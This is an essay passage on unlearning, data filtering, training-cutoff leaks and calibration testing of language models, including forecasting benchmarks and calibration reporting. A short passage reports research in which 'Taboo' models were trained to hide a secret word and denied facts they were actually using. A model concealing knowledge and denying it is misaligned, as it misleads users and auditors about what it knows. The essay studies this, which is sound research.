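*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, separates three outcomes that people often call forgetting: a model can stop producing the information, its internal trace of the information can weaken, or it can behave exactly like a model that never trained on the information. Only the last is true forgetting, and confirming it would require comparing the model with one that never trained on the information, which outsiders don't have for a commercial chatbot.

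In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters on filtered data and tried to keep out medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology. They compared removing whole medical documents with removing only the medical tokens, wherever they occurred. The largest models trained on filtered data scored close to chance on two medical exams.

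On medical text, the largest model trained without medical tokens did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When whole documents were removed instead, the fraction was about 1/30. One likely reason for the difference is that removing medical documents leaves medical remarks in documents about other things, such as a farming report that mentions salmonella. Rathi and Radford recall that the developers of GPT-2, an early model, could get it to produce some basic French even though they had trained it on English documents that only occasionally contained French sentences.

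### How quickly a model relearns

If further training restores an ability very quickly, that suggests the knowledge was there all along but doesn't prove it. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted training on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology, more than ten times as much as earlier suppression methods had withstood. Rathi and Radford measured how many medical tokens their largest models needed to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model. A suppressed model needed 13 times fewer than the model trained without medical tokens, but only 1.5 times fewer than the model trained without medical documents.

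Relearning speed can mislead in both directions. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data for a model with about a billion parameters. After about 20 billion tokens of pretraining, the filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical articles to predict such articles as well as an unfiltered model. So few tokens seem unlikely to have taught it most of medicine. Part of the gain may come from learning the style and vocabulary of medical papers, and part from the biology and general science it had already learned.

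Glarou and Jaggi also trained a model on the filtered data and, once every 50 steps, adjusted it to make some of the removed medical documents less probable. This model needed about 2.1 million tokens to catch up, 20 times as many as the model with filtering alone, even though its training had involved medical documents. Slow relearning therefore doesn't prove that a model has had no contact with the material.

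### How to support a claim of ignorance

To support the claim that a model doesn't know a fact, a researcher has to rule out every way of extracting it. A failed question rules out only one wording, and a failed probe only one way of reading the network. Further training tests more, but the results depend on how long it lasts and what it teaches. A researcher who controls the training text can instead leave out everything that bears on the fact, so that the model has no way to learn it, although it may still guess correctly.

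A model can infer a fact from related material even after researchers remove every sentence that states it, as the Taboo models inferred their secret words. A model trained without any text on vaccination might work out part of the principle from what it knows about infection and immunity, but a model couldn't work out the exact day two principalities signed a treaty unless other texts indicated the date. Controlling the training data therefore best supports claims that a model doesn't know a fact when the fact is arbitrary and researchers have also searched for indirect references to it.

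Even strict control can fail. Several groups have trained models only on old texts, so that they should know nothing of later events. For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters on books and records published between 1700 and 1913. They had to remove library stamps, catalogue entries, web addresses and editors' notes later added to the texts. They also worried that modern annotators and chatbots would introduce modern ideas during post-training, so they limited the example answers to words from an old source passage and a short list of common words such as "the".

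Luo and colleagues point to failures in earlier models. One, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, produced the phrase "Digitized by Google". Another had a cutoff of 1930 but correctly named the US president of 1936. They treat that answer as a leak of later text, but it could also have been a good guess, since Franklin Roosevelt was already governor of New York in 1930. Only a search of the training text could show which it was.

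One team tested its own model, which had a 1913 cutoff, by collecting 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025 and measuring the probability the model assigned to a description of each. The model assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after 1913, while a modern Llama model showed little change over time. This supports the cutoff, but a model may also find accounts of later years harder to predict just because it trained on fewer texts about them. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a classical Chinese model with a cutoff of 1840 and a similar test on year-by-year histories. Later years were also harder to predict for models of older Chinese whose training text didn't end in 1840, including one trained on a collection that contained the test text.

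### A model trained only on classical Chinese

Withholding material can also show whether a model trained only to predict text expresses uncertainty about subjects missing from its training data. Post-training may have taught most chatbots to say "I don't know". Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, trained a small model, with 318 million parameters, only on classical Chinese, the literary language of China until the early twentieth century. The corpus of 1.56 billion tokens contained no English letters or Arabic numerals, and the model had no post-training.

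They wrote 92 prompts about real historical events, 92 about invented events and 92 that added a fictional action to a real event. One of the last group begins with the poet Su Shi passing the imperial examination of 1057, which he did, and then has him present the art of flying. The researchers measured the model's perplexity on each prompt. If *LL* is the average log-probability of the tokens, as in the tests of membership, then

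$$\text{perplexity} = e^{-LL}$$

A perplexity of 30 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens. Average perplexity was 31 for real events, 75 for invented ones and 133 for half-invented ones. The model's probabilities therefore separated real from false history, although it was never given a list of true and false statements.

Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the model encodes facts, since the complete prompts about real events appeared at most once in the training text. But shorter phrases were more common. A phrase about a general setting out from a certain region, which made up most of one real prompt, appeared 40 times, while the corresponding phrase in an invented prompt never did. The invented material also included a talent for flying, which a chronicle is unlikely to mention. Perplexity may therefore reflect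 familiar wording and plausible events as well as knowledge of particular facts.

The researchers also sampled replies and counted phrases that express doubt, such as the classical equivalents of "not known" and "never heard of". Across seven snapshots taken during training, the ratio of the model's perplexity on invented events to its perplexity on real ones rose from 1.21 to 1.50. The model expressed doubt in about 2% to 8% of its replies to unfamiliar questions, with no upward trend. The rise in the ratio is less certain than the final result, because the researchers tracked it on only three real and three invented events.

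On average, the model expressed doubt in 8.3% of its replies to familiar questions and 3.5% of its replies to unfamiliar ones. Chen and colleagues call this the humility paradox. In classical texts, officials often begin a confident answer with a stock phrase such as "this foolish minister does not know". The model learned to use the phrase where such officials use it, so its expressions of doubt did not indicate what it had learned. The comparison uses snapshots of a single training run, and the researchers call it suggestive.

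The researchers ran similar tests on four English GPT-2 models and three Japanese models. Six of the eight models, including their own, had lower perplexity on real events than on invented ones. The two smallest Japanese models didn't. None of the eight expressed doubt significantly more often about unfamiliar questions. The largest GPT-2 model completed a sentence about the population of Mars by putting it at 6.6 billion people.

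Chen and colleagues conclude that models don't learn to say "I don't know" from predicting text alone and need further training. Their results fit that view, but they didn't give any model the further training. Rathi and Radford gave models similar training, teaching them to refuse medical questions and answer others, then tested them on new questions. A model trained without medical tokens refused the new medical questions twice as often as one trained on unfiltered data, and seldom refused the others. Rathi and Radford suggest that it had learned to tell words it had trained on from words it hadn't. Similarly, whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a question depended partly on whether the names in it were familiar.

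### Whether the results apply to ordinary models

Implanting a fact can leave traces in a model that ordinary learning doesn't. The model sees 40,000 documents that all assert the fact during a short period of extra training, whereas it learns most facts during pretraining, where they are scattered among trillions of tokens on other subjects. In an earlier draft of their study, Cywiński and colleagues found that methods that read internal activity were very good at revealing the Taboo word. They later realised that training on almost nothing but the secret had biased the network's activity towards it. When they mixed in ten times as many unrelated conversations, the methods lost most of their success.

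Model size also matters, and its effect varies across results. Slocum and colleagues report that larger models hold implanted facts at least as deeply as smaller ones. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the advantage of filtering over later suppression grew with model size, but the largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters. The classical Chinese model is even smaller, and its failure to express doubt is weak evidence about post-trained chatbots, which often do answer "I don't know."

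The numbers in these experiments therefore don't carry over to commercial models. An auditor's 90% success rate on one family of altered models doesn't mean the method would uncover 90% of what an ordinary chatbot conceals. Failures carry over better, because one clear case is enough to show that an inference is unsafe. Cywiński and colleagues' models denied facts they were using, so a model's denial doesn't establish ignorance unless there is some reason to think the model isn't concealing the fact.

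## Whether a calibration result holds outside the test

Testing an ordinary chatbot on questions with known answers avoids the problem of altered models. But a finding that the chatbot is well calibrated still covers only the model, the set of questions, the way of asking and the signal of confidence, such as a stated percentage, used in the test. In the study by Meyer and colleagues, rewording a request for confidence changed the stated confidence by several points, and changing the questions can have a larger effect.

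### The mix of questions

Suppose a chatbot states 80% confidence on every question in a test. Half the questions are about common topics, such as national capitals, and it gets 95% of those right. The other half are about rare ones, such as forgotten treaties, and it gets 65% of those right. Its overall accuracy is 80%, so over the whole test it is perfectly calibrated. Yet it is underconfident by 15 points on common topics and overconfident by 15 points on rare ones. If a share *r* of someone's questions concern rare topics, the chatbot's accuracy for that person is

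$$0.95 - 0.30\,r$$

If nine out of ten of a historian's questions are about rare topics, 68% of the model's answers will be right, although its stated confidence is always 80%.

A standard breakdown of the Brier score, due to Murphy, helps to show what the average hides:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. Resolution measures how much accuracy varies across confidence levels, and it is zero here because the confidence never changes. Uncertainty is accuracy times (1 − accuracy), which is greatest when half the answers are right.

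| Questions | Accuracy | Reliability | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Common topics | 95% | 0.0225 | 0.0475 | 0.07 |
| Rare topics | 65% | 0.0225 | 0.2275 | 0.25 |

The chatbot is equally badly calibrated in both halves, but its Brier score is much worse in one. A difference in Brier scores between topics may therefore have nothing to do with calibration.

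Real differences between topics can be large. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models 3,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on events. On later questions, Claude Opus 4.1 had a Brier score of 0.102 for geopolitics and 0.205 for sport. Claude Opus 4.6 did worst on geopolitics, with 0.229. The geopolitics scores are rough because there were only 34 such questions, but they differ far more than the two models' overall scores of 0.183 and 0.192.

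Researchers can check calibration separately for each topic and correct it where it is off. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) adjusts the confidence of the open-weight model Qwen3-8B within groups of questions. Grouping by both topic and features of the model's reasoning gave better Brier scores than grouping by topic alone on all four tests (0.155 instead of 0.163 on MMLU-Pro, for example). But researchers have to choose the groups, and the most useful grouping may be by how often each fact appears in the training text. Outsiders can't group questions that way if the developer hasn't published the text.

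Contamination can split a test in the same way. Suppose a chatbot states 90% confidence on each of 100 questions and has memorised the answers to 60 of them from a published answer key. It gets all 60 right, along with 30 of the other 40. Its overall accuracy is 90%, which matches its confidence, but it gets only 75% of the unmemorised questions right. A user's own questions are likely to resemble the 40 it hadn't seen.

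### How many answers a test needs

Even on the right questions, a small test can't say much. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and gets 84 right. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.84 \times 0.16}{100}} \approx 0.037$$

The 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 77% to 91%. The model may be overconfident by several points, but the test can't rule out that it is calibrated. If the model had got 840 of 1,000 right, the interval would run from about 82% to 86%, which would show that it was overconfident.

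Expected calibration error also adds up chance gaps in different bins instead of letting them cancel out. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster answers 300 questions, spread evenly over ten bins, chance alone will produce an error of about 0.06 on average. A published figure of 0.06 on a test of that size is therefore not evidence of miscalibration.

These calculations also assume that the answers are independent. If ten questions ask whether the price of bitcoin will pass ten different levels in the same week, a model that misjudges the market may get most of them wrong. The ten questions then provide little more information than one.

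### Questions about the future

The best protection against contamination is to ask about events that hadn't happened when the developer collected the training data, because that data can't contain the outcomes. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduces such a test, KalshiBench, made up of 300 yes-or-no questions that the prediction market Kalshi settled in October and November 2025. Five models answered the questions and gave a confidence from 0 to 100 for each answer.

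Nel reports calibration errors from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2, and concludes that extra reasoning made calibration worse. GPT-5.2's answers cast doubt on that ranking. The prompt asked for confidence that the outcome would be "yes", but GPT-5.2 seems to have given its confidence in its own answer. It answered "yes" only 69 times, yet gave a confidence of 50% or more on 299 of the 300 questions. A correct "no" with 95% confidence would then have been scored as a 95% chance of "yes" and counted as a large error.

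The table's last column is calculated from Nel's averages, which appear to count a 10% chance of "yes" as 90% confidence in "no". The comparison in that column therefore works whichever way a model read the prompt.

| Model | Answered yes | Confidence of 50% or more | Reported calibration error | Average confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 109 | 123 | 0.120 | 4.5 points |
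| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96 | 257 | 0.284 | 9.4 points |
| Kimi-K2 | 81 | 222 | 0.298 | 12.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 69 | 299 | 0.395 | 14.8 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 72 | 180 | 0.297 | 16.0 points |

All five models were still overconfident on average, but GPT-5.2 was overconfident by about 15 points rather than 40. Only Claude seems to have mostly followed the instruction, so only its reported calibration error can be taken at face value. That error is 0.120, about twice what a calibrated model would get by chance. The other four reported errors partly measure how each model interpreted the prompt.

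Nel also finds that only Claude beat a forecaster who always states the share of questions that resolved "yes". That share was 40%, which gives a Brier score of 0.24, and Claude scored 0.227. The same confusion about the prompt affects the other models' scores. On the Polymarket questions, all four Claude models beat such a forecaster, but by only 0.024 to 0.033. None of the models in that study could search the web.

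### Comparisons with people

The forecasting systems that compete with people usually search for news and combine several models. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which takes half its questions from prediction markets and similar platforms and generates the other half from data series such as share prices. *ForecastBench* (2024) describes the first version, which tested 17 models. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) reports that superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts, still outperformed every model.

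The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 the institute could no longer separate the best systems from the superforecasters. The institute tested whether each system was less accurate than the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. A p-value of 0.14 means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would turn up about one time in seven. Both results are compatible with parity, but also with a modest human lead that the test was too small to detect.

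The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty. It acknowledges that the adjustment grows less reliable with time and plans to collect new human forecasts. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, though teams tend to do better. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable. *Not So Fast* also points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. A system that copies a well-calibrated market will look well calibrated even if it can't estimate the probabilities itself.

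Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids both problems by having people and bots answer the same new questions and hiding the people's forecasts from the bots. For a yes-or-no question, it compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what happened:

$$\text{score} = 100 \ln\frac{P_{\text{bots}}}{P_{\text{people}}}$$

In the second quarter of 2025, the bots' average score was −20.03, which corresponds to giving the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the human forecasters did. In spring 2026, Metaculus measured a score of −1.25 on 99 shared questions, with an interval from −4.87 to 2.37. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26 for the summer. The human forecasters were still slightly ahead, but chance could easily explain a gap that small.

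These comparisons measure overall accuracy, and calibration is only part of it. Epoch AI describes ForecastBench's published score as running from 0 to 100%, with 50% for an uninformed guess. A reader can't tell from this score whether events that a system calls 80% likely happen 80% of the time. Checking this would require the individual forecasts, grouped by probability.

Good calibration on future events is also weak evidence of good calibration on old facts. A model has to weigh evidence about something unsettled to forecast an interest rate decision, but it has to recall the date of a treaty, which historians may have settled long ago. A test that avoids contamination by asking only about the future therefore doesn't show whether the chatbot's 90% confidence in the date 1687 is justified.

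### How later information gets into tests on past events

Waiting for events to happen is slow, so developers often test forecasting systems on past events. For example, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) bases its claim to match superforecasters on past ForecastBench rounds. Such a test works only if nothing written after the forecast date reaches the system.

The test can fail because the researchers choose the wrong date. Li and colleagues treated questions settled on or after 30 June 2025 as later than the models' training data. But their table lists later cutoffs for three of the four Claude models, up to January 2026 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. They based the date on the earliest Claude cutoff, when it needed to come after the latest one. The error may not have mattered much, since Claude Opus 4.1, the one Claude model with an earlier cutoff, had the best score. Still, the study isn't a clean test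 of forecasting for the other three.

Web search can also reveal the answer to a test question. A search for articles from before an election may return a page that its publisher has since updated with the result. Even a list of search results can reveal the outcome if most of the pages discuss the winner's plans for office. Telling the model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the problem. Li and colleagues cite work in which models told to "forget" later events did not behave like models that had never learned of them.

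Developers can also fit a system to past questions even when no outcomes have leaked. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, companies rerun their systems on the same past events to see which changes to instructions and data improve the predictions. This is a sensible way to develop a system, but if a company tries 200 versions and reports the best score, that score will be partly due to luck, and the winning version will probably do worse on new questions. Live leaderboards have a similar problem. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one forecaster warns that if enough systems take part, one will eventually beat the human score by chance.

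### Correcting confidence with known answers

If a model's confidence is wrong in a consistent way, researchers don't have to retrain it. They can collect answers to questions set aside for the purpose, called held-out data, and learn a rule that converts the model's confidence into a better figure. A common rule, Platt scaling, turns a confidence *p* into *p*′ by

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b$$

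The researchers choose *a* and *b* to fit the held-out answers. With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0, a stated 90% becomes 75%, 80% becomes 67% and 50% stays the same. As long as *a* is positive, the rule keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so correcting the numbers this way can't improve discrimination. Temperature scaling is a similar method with a single adjustable number.

The rule works on new questions only if they resemble the held-out ones. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) tested this with two sets of mathematics problems. A correction learned on GSM8K, the easier set, improved calibration on the harder GSMHard, but a correction learned on GSMHard generally made calibration on GSM8K worse. Corrections also didn't transfer reliably between models, and sometimes one model's correction made another's calibration much worse. A company that corrects its chatbot's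 confidence and later replaces the underlying model therefore has to refit the correction.

Contaminated held-out questions cause a less visible failure. The model answers the memorised questions correctly with high confidence, so a rule fitted to those answers also leaves its confidence high on questions that were not in its training data. No such rule would improve the chatbot that always states 80%, because its confidence already matches its accuracy on the held-out mixture.

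Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a single answer with a percentage. The set is meant to contain the right answer at least, say, 90% of the time. Suppose a researcher has 99 treaties whose years she knows. For each one, she subtracts the probability the model gave to the right year from 1, so a high score means the model gave the right year a low probability. She sorts the 99 scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th, which might be 0.85. For a new treaty, she keeps every year whose score is at most 0.85, which means every year with a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gives 0.6 to 1687, 0.3 to 1678 and 0.1 to 1768, her set contains 1687 and 1678.

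The guarantee comes from a counting argument. If the new treaty is drawn in the same way as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. The chance that it falls in the first 90 is 90%, and in those cases the set contains the right year. This holds even if the model's probabilities aren't calibrated, though a poor model will produce larger sets.

However, the 90% is an average over treaties. The sets might contain the right year for every famous treaty but for only 80% of the obscure ones. If the new treaty is more obscure than the 99, its score tends to be high, so the places are no longer equally likely and the guarantee fails. An outsider can choose treaties that look similar, but she can't check whether the training text covered them equally well. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) describes temperature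 scaling and conformal methods as supplying calibration from outside the model, so a user of such a system relies on the researcher's choice of questions as much as on the chatbot.

### What developers ask for and what they report

Developers ask their models to express uncertainty honestly. Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, says Claude should have calibrated uncertainty and avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, says the assistant should express uncertainty when this could affect what the user does, and treats a confident wrong answer as worse than no answer.

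Anthropic's wording covers two aims, that a chatbot be well calibrated and that it convey exactly as much confidence as it has. A chatbot can meet the second aim and still be badly calibrated if it is 95% sure of many falsehoods. Researchers can measure calibration by checking answers, but testing the second aim would also require measuring the chatbot's credences, and it is unproven that models have any.

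Developers seldom publish even the simpler measurement. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed nine technical reports and model cards, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. All nine included results on dozens of tests, but none reported calibration. OpenAI had reported it for GPT-4, including how training with human feedback affected it. The review is small, leaves out later models such as Claude Opus 5.5, and covers only what the companies published. They may have measured calibration privately.

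In their September 2026 proposal, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense ask researchers to publish a calibration score beside every main test result. They want leaderboards to add a column for it and reviewers to treat its absence as a flaw. This would take little extra work on most existing tests, because researchers already mark the answers right or wrong and would only need a confidence for each. Long answers are harder to score this way, because a two-page account of a treaty may contain 30 claims, some right and some wrong, and so has no single mark or confidence to compare.

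A new column would also give developers a new target. A model that reports the same confidence on every question can have a calibration error close to zero, so the new column would need to be accompanied by one for the Brier score or AUROC. Developers could also train a model's confidence on questions much like those in the test, and Yax and colleagues found that the benefit of such training carries over less well to unfamiliar questions.

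For these reasons, it isn't enough to name the signal, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense ask. "This chatbot is well calibrated" is too vague. A well-founded claim would read more like this: "We tested the version released on 3 March, with web search off. We asked for a year and a percentage, in the wording printed below. The 2,000 questions concerned European treaties from 1600 to 1800, and we wrote them in April from archive records that had never been online. The chatbot stated 90% confidence on 400 of them and was right on 352, or 88%, with a 95% interval from 85% to 91%."

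A reader can use each detail to judge when the result stops applying. If the company has updated the model since March, the figure is for a version she can no longer use. If she turns on web search, the answers may come from web pages instead of the model's weights. The dates and the source of the questions make contamination unlikely, although a secondary work could have quoted the same records. If she asks about a treaty from 1450, or one outside Europe, the 88% is only a guess about how often the chatbot will be right.
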